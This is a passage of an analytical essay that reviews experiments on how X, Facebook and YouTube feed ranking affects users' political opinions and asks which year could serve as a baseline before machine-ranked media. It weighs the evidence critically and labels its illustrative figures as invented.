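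The evidence for the loop is thin. The analysis of users' own behaviour covered 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of such actions, which would be about 65 replies split between two parties. The party gap could also arise without a loop if the ranking favoured posts about tradition for everyone, because that would suit users who care more about tradition. Epstein and colleagues say their explanation still needs a causal test.

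Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave it some support. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that predicting replies had contributed more than anything else to users seeing posts designed to anger them. He said that X had begun giving predicted replies 15 times the weight for posts from friends the month before, and that this cut such posts by an order of magnitude. The size of that reduction is his own claim, but it would be odd for him to blame the reply predictor if X had found it harmless.

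### Switching ranking off at Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election campaign, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. Guess and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the switch substantially changed the political content people saw and made them use the services less, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

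Other experiments from the same collaboration also found no change in beliefs. In one, Guess and colleagues removed posts that friends had reshared, which reduced political news in people's feeds.

Bagchi and colleagues objected in a 2024 letter to *Science* that Meta altered its ranking while the study was running. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the two groups fair, but if Meta made its ranked feed tamer than usual during the campaign, the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds would be smaller than in an ordinary month. Gauthier and colleagues consider this a weakness of most research on feeds, including their own, since a company can change its ranking at any time without telling anyone.

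Even without that problem, the experiment could only show what happens when people who are used to a ranked feed lose it.

### Switching in both directions on X

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested the effects of switching X's ranked feed on and of switching it off. X let users choose between the ranked feed, "For you", and the chronological feed, "Following", so the researchers didn't need the company's help. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. About 76% were using the ranked feed, which was the default, and the other 24% had chosen the chronological one.

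The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks, so about half had to switch. In the final survey, 4,965 people answered questions about politics and their use of X, and 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

The table gives results for the four groups, in percent. The policy priorities row gives an average score for how closely people's priorities matched issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The other rows give shares of people.

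| | Stayed chronological | Chronological to ranked | Stayed ranked | Ranked to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Calls investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Has no positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

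The differences between the first two columns estimate the effect of turning ranking on. Turning it on raised the score for Republican priorities by 4.7 points, the share who rejected the investigations into Trump by 5.5 points, and the share without a positive view of Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, by 7.4 points. The differences between the last two columns estimate the effect of turning ranking off and are small enough to be due to chance.

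The researchers also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Turning ranking on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If opinions are normally distributed, that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Turning ranking off moved the index 0.02 standard deviations, also in a conservative direction. If turning ranking off reversed the effect of turning it on, the index should have moved 0.12 the other way. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a shift that large, because the half that tested turning ranking off had three times as many people as the other half.

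Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party. The effects on opinions seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues warn that the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

The positive results come from the 1,206 people who began with the chronological feed, 626 in one group and 580 in the other. Because these groups are small, the true effect could plausibly be from 0.7 to 8.7 points on policy priorities and from 0.8 to 10.2 on views of the Trump investigations. When a study has barely enough people to detect an effect, its statistically significant estimates tend to be too high. The combined index is more reliable, because a difference that large would occur by chance only about 4 times in 1,000, but its plausible range is still wide, from 0.04 to 0.21.

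These people had also actively chosen a chronological feed. They were slightly older, more often had a university education and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the contrast between the effects of switching ranking on and switching it off. But Gauthier and colleagues could not adjust for traits they had not measured. People who like to control what they see might both choose the chronological feed and react more strongly when they lose it.

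### Accounts that stay in the feed

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the contrast to the accounts people follow. Suppose Ana discovers a political activist in the ranked feed and follows him. When she switches back to the chronological feed, she no longer sees the software's suggestions, but she still sees his posts because she follows him.

The researchers checked the first part of this account by comparing what the two feeds showed. Some participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from each.

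| Share of posts, in percent | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6 | 17.1 |
| Liberal | 32.0 | 33.0 |
| From political activists | 21.5 | 27.3 |
| From news organisations | 26.7 | 11.3 |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4 | 51.6 |

Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. A larger share of posts in the ranked feed were conservative, although liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds. The sample was 46% Democrats and 21% Republicans.

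Conservative posts took up only two or three more of every hundred places in the feed, while posts from news organisations took up about fifteen fewer. The shift in opinion could therefore be due as much to the missing news as to the added conservative posts, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks that the feed made traditional media less visible and that more radical voices filled the gap. If she is right, a ranked feed could push opinion in a different direction in another country where the most active voices were not conservative.

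For the second part of the explanation, the researchers looked up the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Among people who began with the chronological feed, those who switched to ranking were 3.7 points more likely to follow a conservative account. They also followed more conservative activists, but not more liberal accounts or news organisations. People who turned ranking off did not detectably change which accounts they followed.

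The chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking now contained 9 points more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not. This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism, since X's ranking did not order those feeds, but only 599 participants ran the extension at the end of the study. If a quarter of them had begun on the chronological feed, as in the whole sample, the comparison involves about 150 people. Even the 3.7-point difference comes from two groups of fewer than 300 people each, and amounts to about ten people. Group averages also can't show whether the people who followed new accounts were the ones whose opinions changed.

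The table of opinions gives the explanation some further support. After seven weeks, people who had switched to ranking gave much the same answers as long-term users of the ranked feed, whether or not those users had kept it. Only people who stayed on the chronological feed answered differently. We would expect this pattern if using the ranked feed changes opinions within weeks and the change lasts. But long-term users had not been randomly assigned to their original feeds, so the resemblance could be a coincidence.

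Twitter had made the ranked timeline the default in 2016, so many of the people with a chronological feed in 2023 had probably used a ranked one before. If exposure to ranking has a lasting effect, they should already have been affected when the experiment began. Perhaps the effect fades over a longer period than seven weeks, or the earlier ranking promoted different accounts. Huszár and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking already favoured the mainstream right in 2020, two years before Elon Musk bought the company, but they did not measure whether it changed anyone's opinions.

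### Hostile posts and YouTube videos

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to raise or lower the position of posts in X's ranked feed that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this changed how users felt about their political opponents, which turning the whole ranking on or off had not done.

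Switching between feeds changes many things at once. On X, turning ranking on showed users more posts from activists, more entertainment and fewer news reports, and the effects of some of these changes may have cancelled each other out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the position of hostile posts, so their experiment gives a better idea of what such posts do. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues is more informative about the overall effect of X's ranking.

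YouTube's recommendations have a worse reputation than the evidence so far supports. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds*, a review of research on radicalisation, cites an article in which Zeynep Tufekci called YouTube "the great radicalizer" because its suggestions seemed to lead viewers to ever more extreme versions of whatever they had watched. An early study of the links between recommended videos supported her claim, finding that YouTube often recommended more extreme channels to viewers of mildly far-right ones.

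A chain of recommendations shows where viewers could go but not whether they went there. Milli and colleagues note that later research found people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. These people were already looking for the videos or had heard about them elsewhere. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts to estimate what viewers would have seen if they had not followed their own preferences. Gauthier and colleagues list that work among several studies that found little evidence of filter bubbles.

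These findings are weak evidence about YouTube in 2012 or 2016. The review reports that YouTube changed its recommendations around 2019, after which, according to some studies, they began to steer viewers towards mainstream media and, in some contexts, away from extreme videos. Tufekci could have been right about the old system even if the new one is harmless, and researchers can no longer run experiments on the old one.

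### Why some experiments found effects and others did not

The results from Meta and X conflict less than they appear to. On Facebook, Instagram and X, turning ranking off for people who were used to it did not detectably change their political opinions. Neither experiment found a change in hostility between the parties. Researchers detected a shift in opinions only when they turned ranking on for X users, which the Meta experiment did not test. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, also calls the findings complementary, but because the platforms work differently and X happened to amplify posts that were both engaging and conservative.

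Both explanations may be partly right. If followed accounts explain the contrast on X, they should matter less on Facebook to the extent that people there follow relatives and friends, because ranking rarely changes those connections. Turning ranking on at Facebook might then have little effect on opinions, even among people who had never used a ranked feed.

Gauthier and colleagues also suggest that a ranking that promoted both sides, unlike X's, might move Democrats left and Republicans right, leaving average opinion unchanged. This is a less convincing explanation of the Meta result, because such shifts would drive the parties apart, and the Meta researchers looked for polarisation as well as changes in opinion.

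Experiments in which people leave a service are consistent with the idea that followed accounts matter. Leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Leaving Facebook or Instagram during the 2020 campaign seemed to reduce support for Trump, although the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. People who leave lose the accounts they follow, which they would keep if they only turned off ranking. But they also lose friends' messages, groups and everything else on the service, so these experiments can't show how much of the effect came from ranking.

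Some effects would go undetected in all of these experiments because they concern how people are connected rather than what any one person thinks. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* looks for such effects in a simulation based on Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022. The model first estimates which posts by politicians and news organisations each user saw, using the behaviour of similar users and how often each account posted. It then estimates which of those posts the user shared.

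The researchers then replaced the first stage with a chronological feed. In every month they simulated, the simulated users shared slightly fewer posts but spread their attention over more accounts, and the audiences of different groups of accounts overlapped more. A survey of individual opinions would not detect this change, so the lack of an effect in the Meta experiment does not rule it out.

Even with the feed unchanged, the simulation makes audiences look more separate and attention narrower than they were in the real data. It also assumes that users share posts only from accounts whose posts they shared the month before. That excludes accounts new to the user, which are central to the explanation of the results on X, so the model can't show whether people would keep the old pattern after their feeds changed.

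Twitter's holdout group offered a better way to measure the effect of turning ranking on. Its members had never had a ranked timeline, and Twitter had assigned them to the group at random, so they had not sought out a chronological feed. Twitter could have turned ranking on for half of them and later asked both halves about politics. Huszár and colleagues used the group only to measure which posts people saw.

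## Whether any year after 2012 can serve as a baseline free of machine influence

Learned models already ranked Facebook's feed and many of YouTube's recommendations in 2012, so neither that year nor any later one is free of machine influence on what people saw. A later year can still serve as a baseline if the researcher estimates how much influence was already present. For research on language models, 2022 is an obvious candidate because OpenAI did not release ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought such models to the public, until the end of November that year.

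The table compares six possible baseline years. The third column gives machine-ranked time as a share of the 22 to 23 billion hours of television that people worldwide watched each day. Adding radio, print and the rest of the internet would make the shares smaller.

| Year | Learned systems in use | Machine-ranked time as a share of television time | Surviving data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Netflix's rating predictions | Not estimated, probably close to zero | Film ratings released by Netflix, time-use surveys |
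| 2008 | Netflix, Google News, Yahoo's front page by the end of the year | Under 0.1% | Published tests from Yahoo and YouTube |
| 2011 | Facebook's feed and YouTube's click model as well | Not estimated, between 2008 and 2012 | Mostly later interviews with staff |
| 2012 | The same, with YouTube now ranking by watch time | About 1% or less | YouTube's total hours, Facebook's experiments |
| 2016 | Neural networks at YouTube, ranked feeds on Instagram and partly on Twitter | 3% to 6% | Company totals, web-browsing records, Twitter's holdout group |
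| 2022 | Ranked default feeds on nearly all large services | Not estimated, almost certainly higher | Experiments from 2020 and 2023, Twitter's published code |

Of these years, 2005 has the least machine influence but is the hardest to compare with the present. Facebook had no feed, YouTube had just opened, and the iPhone had not been released. A comparison with today would therefore measure the effects of phones and online video along with those of ranking. A later baseline avoids some of these changes and offers better data, but it includes more machine influence.

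The worldwide averages also hide large differences between people. Suppose Ana spent 25 minutes in Facebook's feed and two hours watching television one day in 2012. A learned model would have ordered what she saw for 17% of that time. For her grandfather, who had no Facebook account, the share would have been zero. A study of young Facebook users therefore needs an earlier baseline than a study of whole populations.

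### How the result changes with the starting year

The midpoints of the time estimates are about 6 million machine-ranked hours a day in 2008, 190 million in 2012 and 1 billion in 2016. The measured change to 2016 depends on whether the baseline is 2008 or 2012.

| Starting year | Increase by 2016, million hours a day | 2016 level as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 994 | about 170 |
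| 2012 | 810 | about 5 |
| 2016 | 0 | 1 |

Moving the baseline from 2008 to 2012 reduces the increase in machine-ranked hours by less than a fifth, but it reduces the growth multiple from 170 to 5. A 2012 baseline is therefore adequate for reporting the increase in hours but not for reporting growth rates. The uncertainty is large, however, because at the extremes of the estimates, machine-ranked time in 2012 was between 6% and 48% of the 2016 level.

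If ranking has lasting effects, people's accumulated hours matter more than the hours in any one year. If growth was steady between the midpoints, people spent about 78 billion machine-ranked hours from mid-2008 to mid-2012 and about 710 billion over the next four years. Starting in 2012 leaves out about a tenth of the combined total, starting in 2016 leaves out all of it, and starting in 2022 also leaves out the six years after 2016.

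### Social media as a first encounter with AI

Some critics of social media think these missing years matter a great deal. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that software built to maximise clicks may get more of them by changing people than by pleasing them. It gets more clicks from people whose tastes are easy to predict, so it can increase clicks by making people's tastes more predictable.

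Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, spread a broader version of the argument in a March 2023 talk, which You On AI's *The AI Dilemma* summarises. They presented social media as humanity's first contact with AI and language models as the second. Belshaw's *The death of consensus reality* quotes Raskin describing feed ranking as a "curation AI" that chooses which posts and videos reach people. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris called it "a narrow misaligned AI that went rogue".

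On this view, researchers who start a study in 2022 and treat its population as untouched are mistaken, because those people had already lived with ranked feeds for a decade. If such a study finds that language models have hardly changed the variety of what people read, the reason could be that feeds had already changed it.

The time estimates support the claim about scale for 2016, but less strongly for 2012. The phrase "went rogue" is harder to defend, because YouTube's click model was doing what its engineers had trained it to do when it favoured misleading videos, and they replaced its target once they noticed the problem.

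Russell's mechanism requires software that calculates how its choices will alter a user's later tastes, which most published systems of the period did not do. LinUCB estimated only the chance of a click on the next story, and YouTube's 2016 network estimated only the minutes watched from the next recommendation. But engineers compared versions of their software over six to twelve months and kept the ones that raised engagement. If one version made users more predictable and so increased their clicks, the company would have kept it without anyone intending the change or any model calculating it. The experiments on Twitter, Facebook and X did not test whether this happened.

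In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give recommender systems a smaller role. They argue that culture has stayed roughly compatible with human interests partly because ideas have needed people to create them and pass them on. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI could weaken this limit if it came to make, spread and select cultural works itself. In their view, earlier technologies, from the printing press to web analytics, changed how culture spread, but culture still needed people.

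Kulveit and colleagues treat recommenders as an early sign of what more capable systems could do. They write that A/B tests and recommendation algorithms have already made content more addictive, and they compare future artists working for AI audiences with people who now cater to the quirks of social media algorithms. They offer both as illustrations and give no measurements.

Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking how much widely consumed content people make and how much AI makes. By that measure, 2016 would look almost free of machine influence, because people made nearly all the videos on YouTube. Yet learned models selected what viewers watched for perhaps half or more of their viewing hours. A baseline for culture therefore needs two figures, one for who made the content and one for who or what selected it. Kulveit and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the social systems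 they want to measure have no external reference point.

### Small effects and people's own tastes

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) review the evidence on false and extremist content in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, and their findings give reasons to worry less about the missing years. They conclude that researchers have not established large effects of algorithms on people's attitudes or the information they consume. They think people who see a lot of extreme content have mostly sought it out.

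Content that reaches many people can still be a tiny share of what they see. Posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in the feed. Exposure was also very uneven. In one study, 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for 79.8% of the exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020.

Their evidence on recommendations also comes mainly from YouTube. Only 0.4% of its algorithmic recommendations led users to videos from extremist channels. Of the views of videos that researchers had classified as far-right, 41% came from links on other sites and 36% came directly after another YouTube video. In an experiment, bots that started with real people's viewing histories and then followed the recommendations encountered less partisan content than those people had watched.

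This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube's software was turning ordinary viewers into extremists around 2020, but it is much weaker evidence about earlier years. Nearly all the data come from 2016 or later, when learned ranking was already widespread, and Budak and colleagues note that the problems may have been worse before Facebook and YouTube responded to criticism. Their review covers only false and inflammatory content, not whether ranking changed which hobbies people took up or how much news they read.

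Researchers also cannot determine from present tastes how much ranking mattered in the past. Suppose Ana watches football videos every evening, and YouTube recommends football because she watches it. A researcher studying her behaviour this year will attribute her viewing to her own taste. But if a recommendation first got her interested in 2014, part of that taste came from the ranking. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback loops make it hard to separate demand from algorithms. They add that the question of how social media as a whole affects society is probably unanswerable, as it is for television.

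Scientific American describes a vigorous academic dispute over whether the harm is small, citing another commentary in *Nature* that calls online misinformation a bigger threat to democracy than people think. But even if Budak and colleagues are right, their conclusion supports a 2022 baseline only for what people believe, not for what they see. In the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, the ranked feed contained more posts from politically like-minded sources and fewer from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed did.

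### Editors and advertisers came first

One could also object that no year has been free of influence. Newspaper editors chose front-page stories long before Yahoo used a model to do so, and advertisers paid to change what people wanted. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to shape government policy and attitudes to smoking.

Editors, searches and popularity lists already influenced what people read in 2005, so that year was not a natural state in which people simply read what they liked. It is still a better baseline than later years for measuring what learned ranking added, because there was little learned ranking at the time. The effect measured from 2005 is the difference between learned models and those earlier influences.

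The objection matters more when judging whether the change was for the worse, because a baseline year can be used to measure the size of a change but not to decide whether the starting point was better. If ranked feeds reduced the reach of editors who had ignored a minority's concerns, for example, some readers would call that an improvement.

### The argument that managers chose the objectives

Others accept that feeds influenced people but say the influence was human. Rys Farthing told an inquiry that the way a recommender system prioritises content is "code that's written by humans" and that people can change it, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety*.

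YouTube's managers chose watch time, and Facebook's engineers chose how much a reshare should count. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio model a loop in which users' behaviour affects how visible a post is, and its visibility affects their behaviour. In the model, giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation. People choose the weights and are responsible for the result.

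Engineers wrote the program that trained Google's Sibyl model, but the training set the weights that determined which video came first for which viewer. There were far more weights than anyone could have chosen or read through. Managers also failed to foresee some of the results, including some from YouTube's click model.

Suppose we could count the football posts that Ana would see under two objectives and two kinds of formula. These figures are invented.

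| | Objective is clicks | Objective is watch time |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-set weights | 10 | 11 |
| Learned model | 16 | 20 |

Replacing hand-set weights and clicks with a learned model and watch time adds ten posts. The new objective accounts for one of them if the company changes the objective before introducing the model, and four if it does so afterward. The model accounts for the rest. Both divisions are correct. The objective has a larger effect once a model can optimize for it well, so no single share of the ten posts can be attributed to the managers.

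The argument therefore holds as a claim about responsibility, but it does not justify a late baseline, because the feeds of 2016 still differed from those of 2008 in ways that depended on machine learning.

### Why today's chronological feed is not a substitute for the past

If the early feeds are gone, a researcher might try to recreate them by asking people to use a chronological feed now. One problem is that ranking can have a lasting effect on which accounts people follow, as Gauthier and colleagues found on X. A chronological feed in 2026 may therefore show posts from accounts that people followed partly because of ranking.

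The other problem is that ranking may change what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking acts as a selection environment in which some messages get more reach, people who post learn what spreads, and the supply of posts gradually changes for everyone, including readers who have switched ranking off. An experiment can then find no change in readers' beliefs even as the supply changes.

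An invented example shows how much such an experiment could miss. A hundred people each post once a day, half of them calmly and half angrily. Ranking gives an angry post twice the reach of a calm one. Each month, a tenth of the remaining calm posters notice this and start posting angrily. After a year, 14 of the 50 calm posters are left.

| Share of angry posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
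|---|---|---|
| Before anyone adapts | 50% | 67% |
| After a year | 86% | 92% |

After a year, the two feeds differ by 6 points in their share of angry posts. The share readers see has risen by 42 points since before ranking, from 50% in the old chronological feed to 92% in the current ranked one. Comparing the two feeds reveals less of ranking's effect as posters adapt better to it.

Clementson's article is a commentary that proposes a mechanism without estimating its size. Posters have responded in individual cases. YouTube creators changed the length of their videos after March 2012, and Transport for London planned to post fewer alerts when Twitter began reordering posts. Even Budak and colleagues, who doubt that algorithms have large effects on the public, accept that news producers could in theory become more sensational as more people get their news from social media.

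Some of the change would have happened without ranking. A chronological feed also shows how many likes a post received, so posters can learn that anger is popular. In the example, perhaps a few of the 36 people who changed their tone would have done so anyway. Nobody has a good estimate of how many, because platforms' usual tests randomly assign readers rather than posters.

Twitter's holdout group largely avoids the problem of followed accounts, but not this one, because its members read posts by people whose other readers mostly used the ranked timeline.

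### What Australia's feed choice could show

Australia will soon give millions of people some control over their default feed. Its parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). In *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, Hutchinson (2026) described the plan as a possible test for other countries and discussed a switch to chronological defaults.

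The Australian government promised something slightly different in *My feed, My Way*, a September statement by the Prime Minister. Under it, social media companies must notify new and existing users and offer them a choice between a default feed with personalised recommendations and a feed of friends and creators they follow. The statement does not mention time order, so a company might still rank the posts from followed accounts. Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft, explains that companies would have to provide user tools as the minister directs, and those directions could settle such details later.

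The clearest result will be how many people choose each feed. On Twitter in 2016, fewer than 2% switched the ranked timeline off, but they had to find the setting first. The European Union already requires large platforms to offer a feed without profiling, and regulators have complained that companies did not make opting out simple, according to The Straits Times' *Australia targets social-media algorithms with new user-choice rules*. Requiring everyone to choose is a fairer test of what people want, though still an imperfect one. Rashina Hoda, a software engineering professor quoted in The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, worries that years of default settings have made users passive.

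The effects of the choice will be harder to measure, because people who choose the followed-accounts feed will differ from those who don't, and may already have used social media less. Hutchinson reports that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said that engagement falls when people use chronological feeds. In the experiment on X, engagement fell by only 0.06 standard deviations after ranking was switched off, small enough to be due to chance.

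Companies could get round the self-selection by varying the notice at random. Suppose half the users see the followed-accounts option first and 30% of them choose it, while the other half see it second and 20% choose it. If the first half then spends an average of one minute a day less on the service, the effect on those whom the order swayed is

1 minute ÷ (0.30 − 0.20) = 10 minutes a day

This works only if the order of the options affects the time people spend solely through their choice of feed. It also doesn't measure the effect on people who would have made the same choice whatever the order. Outside researchers would need the company's data. Biometric Update's *Australia shifts online safety debate from age checks to platform accountability* reports that the draft law offered approved academics access to it.

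New users may be the most informative group. Australia has banned children under 16 from holding social media accounts since December 2025. A 16-year-old who opens a first account and chooses a feed of only followed accounts will not already be following accounts found through a ranked feed, which removes the problem that Gauthier and colleagues found. However, many of these users will have used social media before, since a majority of Australian children reportedly still have access to it despite the ban. They may also find accounts to follow through software-ranked suggestions.

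No choice made in Australia can restore the old supply of posts, because Australians read posts from all over the world and Australian posters will still write for readers with ranked feeds, at home and abroad. The period of study could also be short. Khaama Press' *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law for Tech Giants* reports that the law takes effect 12 months after its passage, and ABC News reports that the opposition leader has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 elections. At best, researchers will learn what happens when people leave ranked feeds in the late 2020s, which will not tell them what people would have read in 2012.

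### Imperfect baselines in fisheries and climate science

Other fields have also lacked a clean starting point. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named the *shifting baseline syndrome*, in which each generation of researchers takes the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measures losses from there. If a stock shrinks by 30% during each of three successive careers, each researcher reports a 30% loss, but by the end of the third career 66% of the original stock is gone.

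Feeds have changed much faster than fish stocks, so the same mistake can arise within a few years. Biometric Update says older users may remember a feed of only the accounts they followed as "the original model", although Facebook ranked its feed from the start.

Pauly wanted scientists to use old anecdotes. He mentioned a colleague's grandfather who, in the 1920s, was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting caught in his mackerel nets off Denmark, in waters where the tuna later became rare. The equivalents for feeds are saved screenshots, archived web pages, old announcements and engineers' recollections. They can show that something existed, as the grandfather's complaint does, but are poor evidence of how much of it there was.

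Climate scientists knowingly use a baseline that begins after human influence did. They usually measure global warming from the average temperature of 1850 to 1900. Factories had already been burning coal for decades, but this is the earliest period with enough thermometer readings around the world to estimate a global average reasonably well. In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimated that human activity warmed the planet by between 0 and 0.2°C from about 1750 to that baseline period. Anyone who wants the full human contribution can add that amount to the warming measured since then.

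A researcher could treat 2012 the same way, by publishing the change since that year together with a starting level of 88 to 292 million machine-ranked hours a day. This would provide a usable baseline without pretending that the starting level was zero. The climate method doesn't transfer completely, though. Averaging over fifty years works because temperature changed slowly then, whereas machine-ranked time more than doubled each year between 2008 and 2012. Climate scientists can also estimate earlier warming from physics and from records such as ice cores, but no comparable record preserves the feeds that Facebook showed its users in 2008.

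Temperature is also a single quantity, while ranking affects what people see, choose and believe by different amounts, so each of the three needs its own baseline.

| Outcome | Possible starting year | Machine influence to state at the start |
|---|---|---|
| What people see in feeds and online video | 2008 | 1 to 10.5 million machine-ranked hours a day |
| What people choose to watch and read | 2012 | 22 to 73 million hours a day, if ranking caused a quarter of machine-ranked time |
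| What people believe | 2008 or earlier | Probably close to zero |

As a baseline for choices, 2012 is a compromise, because researchers can use YouTube's viewing totals and Facebook's experiments from that year on. The 2012 figure is the weakest of the three figures because it relies on a discount taken from data on Amazon clicks.

Beliefs allow an earlier baseline because pollsters were asking the public the same questions long before feeds existed. A researcher whose survey began only in 2012 could still state a range for ranking's effect. Switching ranking on moved opinions on X by 0.12 standard deviations in 2023. If ranking had the same effect on everyone who used Facebook in 2012, and 40% of adults did, it would have moved the population's average opinion by about 0.05 standard deviations. A range from zero to 0.05 is a cautious allowance and may be too generous, because Facebook in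 2012 was a very different service whose users had more friends and fewer activists in their feeds.
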